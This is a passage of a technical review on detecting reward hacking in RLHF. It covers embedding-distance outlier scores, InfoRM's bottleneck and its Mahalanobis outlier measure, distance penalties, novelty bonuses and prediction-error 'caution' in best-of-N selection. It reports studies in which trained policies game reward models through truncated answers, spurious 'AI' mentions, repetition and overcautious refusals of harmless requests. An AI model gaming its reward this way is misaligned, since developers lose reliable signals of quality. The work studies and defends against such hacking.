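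Normalization doesn't help if the embedding lengths already vary about as much as the fitted normal distribution predicts. In two models trained with a particular recipe, it increased the share of missed outliers by nearly three percentage points. A developer can check the lengths by drawing random vectors from the fitted distribution and comparing their lengths with the real ones. If the real lengths vary much more, normalization is worth trying.

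The order of centring and length normalization affects which responses look unusual. Suppose the embeddings share a coordinate equal to 100, and two responses have offsets of 3 and 30 in another coordinate. Dividing by the length turns these offsets into 0.03 and 0.29, so the second response still looks more unusual. Subtracting the mean first removes the shared coordinate, so dividing by the length then turns both offsets into 1 and the difference disappears. But without centring, a rogue dimension that varies will dominate the length and rescale all the other coordinates.

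Müller and Hein tested no language models, and part of their gain may not carry over to reward models. They measured distance from the nearest of 1,000 category means, using one covariance for all categories. Normalization made the categories' spreads more alike, so the shared covariance fit them better, but preference data have no such categories.

Normalizing a reward model's embeddings would also discard their length, which is a warning sign. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that embedding lengths spread out too much during Bradley-Terry training and that this is the main source of overoptimization. They note that embeddings tend to be longer where rewards are high, which is where optimization moves the policy. When they normalized the scores during training, the reward models agreed less with the gold model in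 every test, and they take this as evidence that the length carries useful information. It seems best to compute the normalized distance and report the length separately.

### Adjusting for local density

Length normalization reduces hubs only in some models, and Nielsen and colleagues list about ten methods designed to reduce them. One of the oldest, local scaling, replaces the squared distance d² between two points with d²/(s₁s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the points' distances to their own k-th neighbours. For a new response and its k-th neighbour, d equals s₁, so the result is d/s₂, which is the usual outlier score divided by the neighbour's distance to its own k-th neighbour.

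Suppose poems in the reference set are typically 4 units from their k-th neighbour, and code responses are typically 1 unit from theirs. A code response 3 units from its k-th neighbour looks more familiar than an ordinary poem if we compare raw distances. Scaling by these typical distances gives the code response a score of 3 and the poem a score of 1.

Computing all the neighbour distances for 200,000 stored embeddings of 4,096 numbers each takes about as many multiplications as running an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 20,000 tokens, and the developer has to do it only once. The main drawback is that new responses can look familiar just because they are near an isolated reference response. If the reference response's own k-th neighbour is 10 units away, a new response 8 units from it would score only 0.8. There seems to be no published test of local scaling on reward models.

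### Measurements on reward models

Most of this evidence comes from image encoders or ordinary language models, but two studies have measured the geometry of reward models directly. Hong and colleagues computed the embeddings' effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions they effectively use. For a Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench.

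Such a low rank suggests that hubs may be less common in reward models than one would expect from the number of coordinates. But the increase is a problem for the Mahalanobis distance, because new responses vary in directions in which the training responses hardly vary. The increase seems to come mostly from ordinary Bradley-Terry training, although RM-Bench's texts also differ from the training data. When Hong and colleagues trained a similar model with a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each batch towards zero, the effective rank was about 33 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. The mismatch under ordinary training is another reason to compare distances on training and held-out data.

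*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) studies the distance between the two embeddings in a preference pair, using reward models based on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. A pair's effect on the reward head during training is proportional to this distance, so pairs with similar embeddings change the model little, even when it ranks them wrongly. The paper corrects for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance. With Gemma-2B, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 73.6%. Using cosine similarity instead gave 71.9%, and averaging the embeddings over tokens gave 69.7%. These results favour the Euclidean distance between final-token embeddings for weighting training pairs, but they don't test it for finding outliers.

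The scale of the distances also drifted during training, and accuracy fell to 67.8% without a running average to adjust for it. A threshold on raw Euclidean distance is therefore unlikely to work for a later version of the same reward model. A Mahalanobis distance without a ridge term adjusts to a uniform change of scale once the developer recomputes the mean and covariance.

Distances also differed by task, with the two embeddings closest in reasoning pairs, where one response may contain a single decisive mistake, and farther apart in chat and safety pairs. Normalizing the embeddings just before the reward head did not remove this difference. Because halving a difference vector halves the confidence width of the reward difference, reasoning comparisons will tend to look more certain than others, even though the model often has difficulty telling those responses apart. A developer can partly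 correct for this by ranking each pair's width only against the widths of other pairs from the same kind of task.

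## Training a latent space in which reward hacks stand out

A developer who is still training the reward model can try to shape its embeddings so that hacked responses lie far from ordinary ones, instead of correcting for distorted geometry in a fixed model. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reward model with a narrow extra layer for this purpose. The 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, added the Mahalanobis distance and a penalty based on it.

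### The information bottleneck

InfoRM replaces the reward head with two steps. A linear layer first turns the final-token embedding into a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation τⱼ for each coordinate of a latent vector s, which usually has 128 coordinates. During training, the model draws each coordinate at random,

sⱼ = mⱼ + τⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise,

and a small neural network g then computes the reward from s. Training maximizes the average over preference pairs of

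log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) − β(KL⁺ + KL⁻),

where s⁺ and s⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, and each response's KL term is

KL = ½ Σⱼ (mⱼ² + τⱼ² − 1 − log τⱼ²).

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The KL term measures how far the distribution of s is from a standard normal distribution, which penalizes coordinates for carrying information about the response. A coordinate with mⱼ = 0 and τⱼ = 1 adds nothing to the loss, but it has the same distribution for every response and so carries no information. A coordinate with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a KL term of 0.82. With β = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, this adds 0.16 to the loss per pair. Training favors using the coordinate only if that lowers the preference term by more than 0.16. Setting the mean to ±2 and the standard deviation to 0.1 would add 0.76 per pair, which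 is more than the entire loss of a model that guesses (0.69).

The KL term penalizes relevant and irrelevant information alike. The theoretical objective penalizes only the information in s about the text that the label doesn't already explain. That quantity is hard to compute, so Miao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that covers all the information in s about the text. Training therefore tends to remove features that don't help predict labels, but it can keep a spurious feature, such as length, if annotators' choices correlate with it.

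The bottleneck is in effect a deliberate feature collapse. A policy can't raise its reward through a feature that the latent vector no longer contains, but neither the reward nor the distance can reflect a flaw that the vector has lost.

The smaller space makes distances easier to use. For a response six standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in the rest, cutting about 4,000 directions to 128 would raise the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from about 0.61 to above 0.9. The covariance is also easier to estimate. With normally distributed vectors and 5,000 independent reference responses, the 99% chi-squared threshold would flag about 2% of ordinary new responses in 128 dimensions, compared with practically all of them in 4,096.

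The bottleneck should also reduce the influence of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so encoding its topic increases the information penalty but usually does little to help predict which response the annotator preferred.

### Measuring the share of outliers

The 2025 procedure compares the policy's responses with those of the SFT model:

1. Compute the latent vectors of responses from both models.
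2. Fit a mean and covariance to the SFT model's vectors, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² of each policy response.
3. Convert D² to a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as s has coordinates would exceed it.
4. Report the share of policy responses with a p-value below 0.01. This share is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

For a latent vector of 128 numbers, a p-value below 0.01 means a D² above about 168. If 70 of 1,000 policy responses exceed this, the MOP is 7%.

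The p-values are less exact than they look, partly because the researchers discard the most extreme SFT responses before fitting. In a footnote, they say they also apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors to make hacked responses easier to identify as outliers. The footnote doesn't specify the mapping, so it's unclear how much of the separation comes from InfoRM's training and how much from this extra step. A developer who uses MOP should measure its normal level on new SFT responses.

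The 2024 version used a different measure, the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the policy's responses into clusters in the latent space, finds the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response, multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and adds up the results. With 900 responses in a cluster 0.2 units from the nearest SFT response and 100 in a cluster 5 units away, the index is 180 + 500 = 680. Unlike MOP, the index doubles if the developer samples twice as many responses.

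The index can also miss scattered outliers. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, leaves isolated points unassigned, and the published pseudocode appears to treat all of them as one cluster. If these points lie on opposite sides of the SFT responses, their average could fall among those responses and add almost nothing to the index. MOP avoids this problem because it tests each response separately.

Miao and colleagues also used the index to decide when to stop training. Their rule is to stop the run if the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. When they trained a policy on helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

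### Do hacked responses appear as outliers?

The 2025 experiments used four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The researchers fine-tuned each on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data, and optimized policies with PPO. They then sampled responses to prompts from 15 datasets and asked GPT-4 which responses were hacked.

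The hacked responses were consistently further from the SFT responses than the policy's other responses were, for all four models and all 15 datasets. The researchers plot these distances but don't report an AUROC or a false alarm rate, so it's hard to say how many hacks a given threshold would catch.

The result also covers only the kinds of hack that GPT-4 was instructed to label, which are responses that repeat themselves severely, refuse a harmless request out of excessive caution, or wander far from the question. One example of the third kind correctly describes the soil that cacti need and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors. These are known and fairly obvious failures. A response that flatters the user or cites invented sources would count as normal unless it also met one of the three criteria, so the experiments don't show whether such responses stand out.

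A gold reward model would have given a broader test of the outliers, which Miao and colleagues checked against GPT-4's labels. They did run simulations with a gold model in 2024, but used them to test InfoRM as a reward model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxies had up to 1.4 billion. The gold reward kept rising during training with InfoRM, even when they mislabelled 25% of the pairs, while it fell with an ordinary reward model.

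MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but stayed low throughout for those trained with InfoRM. The researchers published the curves for all 15 datasets only for Llama 2. They always computed MOP in InfoRM's latent space, even for policies trained with an ordinary reward model, so a developer could keep an ordinary reward model for training and use InfoRM only as a monitor. With Llama 2, stopping training when MOP indicated a problem gave a better policy than training with an ordinary reward model to the end, with or without a KL penalty.

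On one dataset with Llama 2, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, but the Euclidean distances of the two groups overlapped heavily and the cosine distances were nearly all close to zero. One possible reason is that the KL term pushes the mean of an unused coordinate towards zero for every response, which leaves it with almost no variance. If the standard deviation of those means is 0.02, a policy that shifts the mean by 0.2 adds 100 to D² but only 0.04 to the squared Euclidean distance. If this explanation is right, a developer should compute distances from the means mⱼ rather than from sampled values, because the random noise in the samples would give the coordinate a variance of about 1, and the same shift would then add only 0.04 to D².

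### Outliers in an ordinary reward model

Both versions of the work compare InfoRM with an ordinary reward model. In the ordinary model's embedding space, the responses were more spread out, and many outliers were not hacks. The researchers conclude that outliers there do not reliably indicate hacking, and that their index, MOP, and the matching penalty should be used only with InfoRM.

This is the most direct published evidence on using outliers in an ordinary reward model to find individual hacks. It is consistent with AdvPO's correlations, which were between averages over a training run, because the average distance can rise as hacking spreads even if many of the most distant responses are fine. But a developer who uses distances in an ordinary reward model to reject or penalize single responses should expect many false alarms.

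The comparison is weak, however, because it consists of t-SNE plots, which reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but can badly distort larger distances, so a point that looks isolated in the plot may not have a large Mahalanobis distance. The researchers also didn't try subtracting baseline responses to the same prompt, which might have removed some of the harmless outliers.

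It's also unclear whether the information bottleneck is what makes hacked responses stand out. In 2024, Miao and colleagues varied β and found that hacked responses still appeared as outliers at β = 0.0001. That is a thousandth of the recommended value, so the KL term should have little effect. The narrow layer alone may be enough to separate the hacked responses. A simple test would be to compare against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a 128-number layer before its reward head, but no one seems to have published that comparison.

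The KL term matters more for preventing hacks than for making them visible. For policies trained on InfoRM with β below 0.1, MOP rose sharply late in the run. Too much compression also hurt. The policy's win rate against the SFT model on harmlessness prompts, leaving out ties, fell from 75.8% at β = 0.1 to 54.6% at β = 2. The win rate was also lower with a latent vector of 16 numbers (60.8%) or 512 (64.8%) than with one of 128 (75.8%).

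### Penalizing the distance

The 2025 version also uses the distance during training. IBL (information bottleneck latent regularization) replaces the reward r with

r − γD,

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses and γ is usually 0.1. With 128 coordinates, a typical SFT response has a D of about 11.3 and loses 1.13 points. A response just past the 1% threshold, with a D of 13, loses 1.30 points, and one with a D of 30 loses 3 points. The penalty therefore barely distinguishes typical responses from mild outliers and mainly discourages extreme ones.

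A KL penalty can discourage a harmless change of wording, whereas IBL does not penalize any change that leaves the latent vector the same. IBL also takes less compute, because a KL penalty requires running the SFT model on every response.

The researchers argue that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximizes the lowest reward that is plausible given the preference data. For a linear reward head, that means subtracting a multiple of the confidence width. If the two responses in each of N pairs are independent draws from the SFT model, and their latent vectors have mean zero and covariance S, then the products zz' that make up M average 2S. M is then about 2NS, and the width becomes

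√(s'M⁻¹s) ≈ D/√(2N).

So under these assumptions, the confidence width and the Mahalanobis distance rank responses identically.

But the assumptions don't match the experiments. InfoRM computes the reward with a neural network instead of a linear head. The preference data came from Anthropic's dataset, not from the SFT models whose responses supply S. And the two responses in a pair are not independent, since they answer the same prompt. If the prompt accounts for 90% of the variance in some direction, the difference vectors have only a tenth of the assumed variance there, and the true width is 3.2 times what the assumptions imply. The bottleneck should make this last problem smaller than in an ordinary reward model, but the researchers didn't measure by how much.

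The proof also treats the worst case for the average response as if it were the average of each response's worst case. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with offsets of 3 and −3 in a direction where the head is uncertain. Any error in the head's weight for that direction raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount, so the average reward doesn't change. IBL still penalizes both responses, so it is more pessimistic than the objective the proof starts from, and the case for it depends mostly on the experiments.

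GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM and IBL with policies trained with InfoRM and either a KL penalty or no penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Language model | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness | KL penalty, helpfulness | KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
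| Llama 3 8B | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |

IBL outperformed training without a penalty mainly on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM's policies still produced some hacked responses. Its large advantage over the KL penalty was on helpfulness prompts. IBL was only slightly better than no penalty there, so the KL penalty had probably made those policies worse. A weaker KL penalty might have reduced this gap but perhaps allowed more hacking on harmlessness prompts, a trade-off that IBL appears to partly avoid.

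Without IBL, InfoRM's policies didn't always win. On harmlessness prompts, they lost to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, for both Qwen2.5 (29.7% to 37.8%) and Llama 3 (25.1% to 27.3%). With IBL, they won both comparisons. The researchers didn't compare IBL with a distance penalty on an ordinary reward model, such as AdvPO's.

MOP can't show whether IBL reduces hacking, because MOP is computed from a distance that IBL directly lowers. For the same reason, choosing γ for a low MOP will always favour a stronger penalty. GPT-4's hack labels are better evidence, and GPT-4 also labelled Llama 2's responses as hacks less often under IBL. But GPT-4 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so neither measure would reveal a flaw that GPT-4 tends to overlook.

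### Tests by other researchers

Two independent studies from 2026 tested InfoRM as a reward model, with mixed results. There seem to be no independent tests of MOP or IBL.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used InfoRM with its recommended settings as a baseline for their own method. On pairs of mathematical solutions, InfoRM chose the correct one 66.1% of the time, close to an ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the policy trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of test problems, down from 66.9% before training, while the policy trained with the ordinary reward model solved 67.8%. On five other sets of problems, the figures were 49.9% with InfoRM and 83.1% with the ordinary reward model.

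Yang and colleagues found that the InfoRM policy often wrote truncated solutions without a final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high. They also found that InfoRM gave longer solutions lower scores, which may have encouraged the truncation. The bottleneck could have contributed too. If nearly all solutions in the preference data were complete, information about completeness would not have helped predict which one was preferred, and the KL term would have pushed the model to discard that information. In that case, MOP would probably have missed the truncated solutions as well.

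In tests on dialogue, InfoRM's bottleneck reduced the reward model's reliance on a spurious feature, even though that feature predicted the training labels. The prefix "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, but it was unrelated to quality in the test pairs. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and InfoRM's by 4.0.

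In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested a harder case, in which the spurious feature came with better responses. They trained a language model whose good responses tended to mention "AI" and whose poor ones didn't, and built preference data from its output. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1%, only the rejected one did. During PPO with an ordinary reward model, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. With InfoRM, the share reached at most 59%, but the policy's win rate against the initial model reached only 64%, compared with over 90% for a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others. In best-of-N selection, InfoRM favoured the biased responses about as much as the other reward models did.

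MOP would probably miss this bias, though Hahm and colleagues didn't measure distances. The initial model already mentioned "AI" in about a fifth of its responses, so such responses would be in the reference set, and new ones would look ordinary however common they became. Even when MOP does rise, it doesn't identify the feature that the policy is exploiting. *IR³* (2026), which uses InfoRM as a baseline, makes a similar criticism of such methods and instead tries to find and suppress the specific features responsible.

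## The same quantity as a bonus: novelty in exploration

AdvPO and IBL lower a response's reward when its embedding is unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used nearly the same quantities with the opposite sign, as bonuses that encourage an agent to try new things. Their findings on when these bonuses work and how they fail also apply to penalties.

### From counting visits to the confidence width

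Suppose an agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the squares of a maze. Give each state a one-hot embedding, with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others. The agent observes a reward on every visit, so M can sum over single embeddings. It is then diagonal, and the entry for a state with n visits is n + λ. The confidence width is

√(e'M⁻¹e) = 1/√(n + λ).

With λ = 1, the width is 1 for a state with no visits and 0.1 for a state with 99 visits.

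Preference data constrain only differences in reward. If annotators compare two one-hot responses 99 times, the width of the difference is 0.10, but each response's own width is still 0.71.

Count-based exploration adds a multiple of 1/√n to the reward. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that counts are of little use in large environments, where an agent rarely sees the same state twice. They replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a model that assigns a probability to each screen of a video game. Let ρ be the probability of a screen, and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/T and (N + 1)/(T + 1), where N is the screen's count and T is the total. Solving for N gives

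N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is 9.9. If it rises from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is only 0.98, because a single viewing would have changed the model less if it had already been trained on many similar screens.

Their bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.05 times the confidence width with λ = 0.01. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to navigate 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

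Linear bandit algorithms extend the idea to arbitrary feature vectors by choosing the option with the highest estimated reward plus b times the confidence width. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared width instead, and builds the matrix only from states visited in the current episode. With one-hot features, this bonus is 1/(n + λ). If λ = 1, an unvisited state gets 100 times the bonus of a state with 99 visits, compared with 10 times for the unsquared width. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that bonuses no larger than a multiple of 1/n can't guarantee near-optimal exploration, because they lead to too little of it. The proof doesn't directly cover a bonus that resets every episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) treats count and elliptical bonuses as cases of one framework.

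### Prediction error as novelty

Neural networks usually predict better on inputs like their training data, so prediction error can also measure novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks, a target and a predictor. The target has random weights that never change. The predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

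Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in what the network has to predict, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is novelty, but using a fixed network as the target removes the second and third, because its output isn't random and the predictor can be large enough to represent it. With this prediction error as a bonus, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

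However, the error does not reliably track visit counts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses several random targets and trains the predictor on a randomly chosen one at each visit. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of n random draws, and the variance of that average is 1/n of the variance of a single draw, so n can be estimated from the predictor's output. In the paper's test, the bonuses were closer to the ideal 1/√n pattern with this method (KL divergence 0.048) than with a single target (0.095).

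### When to add and when to subtract

Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2.0 and a width of 0.1, and response B has an estimated reward of 1.5 and a width of 1. With b = 1, adding the width gives 2.1 for A and 2.5 for B, so an optimistic algorithm chooses B. Subtracting it gives 1.9 and 0.5, so a pessimistic one chooses A.

Suppose B's true reward is only 1.0. If annotators will judge B, choosing it does little harm, because their labels will correct the estimate. If no new labels will arrive, a policy that chooses B will keep making the same mistake. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, make this argument for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. An agent that can act in its environment will try an action it overrates and discover the real result. An offline agent can't, so the researchers subtract the novelty bonus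 instead of adding it.

PPO with a frozen reward model is offline in this sense. The policy generates new responses throughout training, but no annotator judges them. A developer who alternates between labelling and policy training could use the same matrix for both, adding the width when choosing responses to label and subtracting it when training the policy. Das and colleagues did the former by sending annotators the pairs whose difference vectors had the greatest width. This works only if annotators can recognize the mistakes. If they also prefer invented citations, labelling more responses that contain them will lower the reward model's uncertainty while leaving the score wrong.

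Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, apply the same rule without computing a width. They fit the reward model by minimizing

preference loss − s·α·J(r),

where J(r) is the best result any policy could achieve under the reward function r, after a KL penalty, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. When new labels will arrive, s is 1. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, the fit then favours one that promises high rewards somewhere, and the policy goes there and collects labels that test the promise. When the data are fixed, s is −1 and the fit favours reward functions that promise less. Adding a constant to every reward would change J(r) without changing the preference loss, so Mei and colleagues require rewards to average zero over a fixed distribution of responses. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of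 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents the same rule.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) subtracts a more general quantity when the data are fixed. This quantity is the largest possible ratio of how much two preference functions differ on a new pair to how much they differ on the training pairs. If the functions are linear in the embedding, it equals the confidence width of the new pair's difference vector, except for how λ is treated.

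Uncertainty about a reward can justify raising it as well as lowering it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², and derives two replacements for it, μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first comes from averaging over the uncertainty in a Bayesian model, and the second from assuming that an adversary chooses the reward. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the adjustment is five points in either direction. With fixed data, a developer who followed the Bayesian derivation would give the largest increases to the responses with the most uncertain rewards, which is the opposite of what's needed.

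### Lessons from anti-exploration

A penalty has to apply to the responses or actions whose value is uncertain. Rezaeifar and colleagues note that subtracting novelty from the rewards in a fixed dataset has almost no effect, because everything in the dataset is familiar. They instead subtract it from the estimated value of the action the agent would take next, which may not be in the data. PPO and best-of-N selection avoid this problem because the reward model scores the policy's own responses. But *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also derives a version that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, where the penalty becomes a margin between the two responses in each pair. A distance score might have little effect there, since both responses are in the training data.

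Subtracting a distance is also equivalent to changing the KL penalty's reference model. Suppose the training objective subtracts γD from the reward and has a KL penalty of strength β towards the SFT model. The same policy would be optimal without the distance term if the reference model were the SFT model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−γD/β) and then rescaled. With γ and β both 0.1, this change makes a response five units further out than another about 150 times less probable relative to it than before. Rezaeifar and colleagues derive a similar connection for offline agents.

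They found that random network distillation separated familiar actions from unfamiliar ones poorly in simulated robotics tasks, so they used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder instead. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and found that distillation separated the actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The only difference they could find in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target.

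Yet agents trained with this penalty did badly. The policy couldn't find low-penalty actions by gradient descent, even when Nikulin and colleagues removed the task reward from its objective. Changing how the target network combined the state with the action solved the problem. A score can therefore detect outliers well but be hard for a policy to learn from. Best-of-N selection avoids this difficulty because it only ranks finished responses.

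### "Caution" in best-of-N selection

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied a prediction-error penalty to a reward model and called it caution, the reverse of curiosity. Their target is the first ten layers of the reward model itself, an OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, rather than a random network. The predictor is a separate network that learns to reproduce the tenth layer's output.

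Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with responses written by the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This needs no preference labels. It also means that the penalty measures how far a response is from the policy's typical answers, not from the reward model's training data. For a new response, they computed the squared prediction error, rescaled both the error and the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and combined them. They give the combined score as the reward minus λ times the error, but in their results λ = 1 means the penalty alone, so the score was apparently

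(1 − λ) · reward − λ · error.

With their preferred λ of 0.8, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward.

They then generated up to 512 responses per problem and checked whether the selected one was correct. Besides new GSM8K problems, they used MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which has other kinds of reasoning problems. The predictor had not been trained on either of these two benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy in percent at the best N and at N = 512.

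| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward worked best, so using the reward model made results worse.

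Much of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs. In one example, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 gave a wrong answer without the hash signs, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct and properly formatted answer to another problem rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, and that the penalty alone at least filters out those in the wrong format. A simple check for the hash signs would do the same, but they don't report comparing the penalty with such a check.

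The choice of features mattered a lot. The next table compares the reward model's features with a random target network on GSM8K at N = 512.

| λ | Reward model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

More accurate predictors were worse at detecting unusual responses. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simplified ones, but accuracy at the largest N was 78.4 to 80.2% with the full architecture and 81.3 to 82.2% with the simplified ones. Yu and colleagues explain that the stronger predictors also reproduced the features of unusual responses. Using more of the reward model's layers seemed to help. On 100 problems, final accuracy rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten.

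The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward itself, which is more than a distance score needs. Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on the same features, so it's unclear whether the extra network is worthwhile. They also didn't train a policy against the penalty, which would have tested whether optimization can find bad responses with a low prediction error.

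The theory in *From Curiosity to Caution* connects prediction error to the confidence width. Suppose the predictor and target are linear and the training embeddings vary only within some subspace. Training never changes the predictor's weights on directions outside that subspace, so those weights keep their random starting values. The squared error on a new response is then roughly proportional to the squared distance of its embedding from the subspace. As λ in the confidence width approaches zero, λ times the squared width approaches the same squared distance.

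The theory also assumes that the true reward depends only on directions inside the subspace, while the learned reward has spurious weights outside it. If the spurious part of the reward varies as much as the true part, ordinary best-of-N achieves 71% of the best possible true reward at every N. With the right penalty, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit as N grows, so the share approaches 100%. But the true reward keeps rising with N even without the penalty, so the theory doesn't explain why accuracy falls in practice. Gao and colleagues' analysis of normally distributed noise has the same limitation.

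### From noisy televisions to harmless variety

The best-known failure of curiosity bonuses is the noisy-TV problem. An agent that gets a bonus for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents learned far more slowly when their maze contained a television that changed channels at random.

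*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In half the cells of a grid, the agent sees 200 new random bits on every visit. Guessing ½ for every bit gives an error of 7.07, and no prediction of random bits can do better on average. After 35,000 steps, an agent using a curiosity method from 1991 had an average error of 7.11 on the other half of the grid, where the patterns are predictable. It had learned essentially nothing there, presumably because it spent its time among the random cells.

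Irrelevant details can also make a count useless as a measure of novelty. Henaff and colleagues tested an exploration method that gives a bonus only for observations that are new in the current episode. It failed completely in games whose observations included a clock, because the changing time made every observation new. Counting only the agent's position solved one task but failed on another, while counting the game's text messages solved the second task but failed on the first.

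When prediction error is subtracted as a penalty, a detail that makes every response equally unfamiliar does no harm, because it lowers all scores by the same amount. A detail that varies between responses is worse, because it penalizes harmless variety, such as an unusual but valid method of solving a problem. Suppose such a solution has a reward two standard deviations above average and a prediction error one standard deviation above average. With λ = 0.8, it scores −0.4. A routine answer with a reward one standard deviation below average and an error half a standard deviation below average scores higher, at 0.2.

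This mistake lasts longer with a penalty than with a bonus. An exploring agent's count bonus for something harmless but new shrinks as the agent revisits it, from 1 to 0.1 after 99 visits in the one-hot example. A penalty based on fixed data never shrinks. It also teaches the policy to avoid harmless new responses, so they are unlikely to appear in the next round of labelling unless the developer looks for them.

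Henaff and colleagues reduced the influence of irrelevant details by training their encoder to predict which action the agent had taken between two observations. This encoder tends to discard anything the agent can't affect, such as a clock. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this approach fails if the agent has the television's remote control. A language model always has this kind of control, because it chooses every word of its response. Training a reward model's encoder on preferences filters out irrelevant details better, but risks feature collapse.

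## Why an outlier need not be a reward hack, and a hack need not be an outlier

A distance penalty helps most if the reward model's errors are mainly on unfamiliar responses. But reward models also misscore some familiar responses and score many unfamiliar ones accurately.

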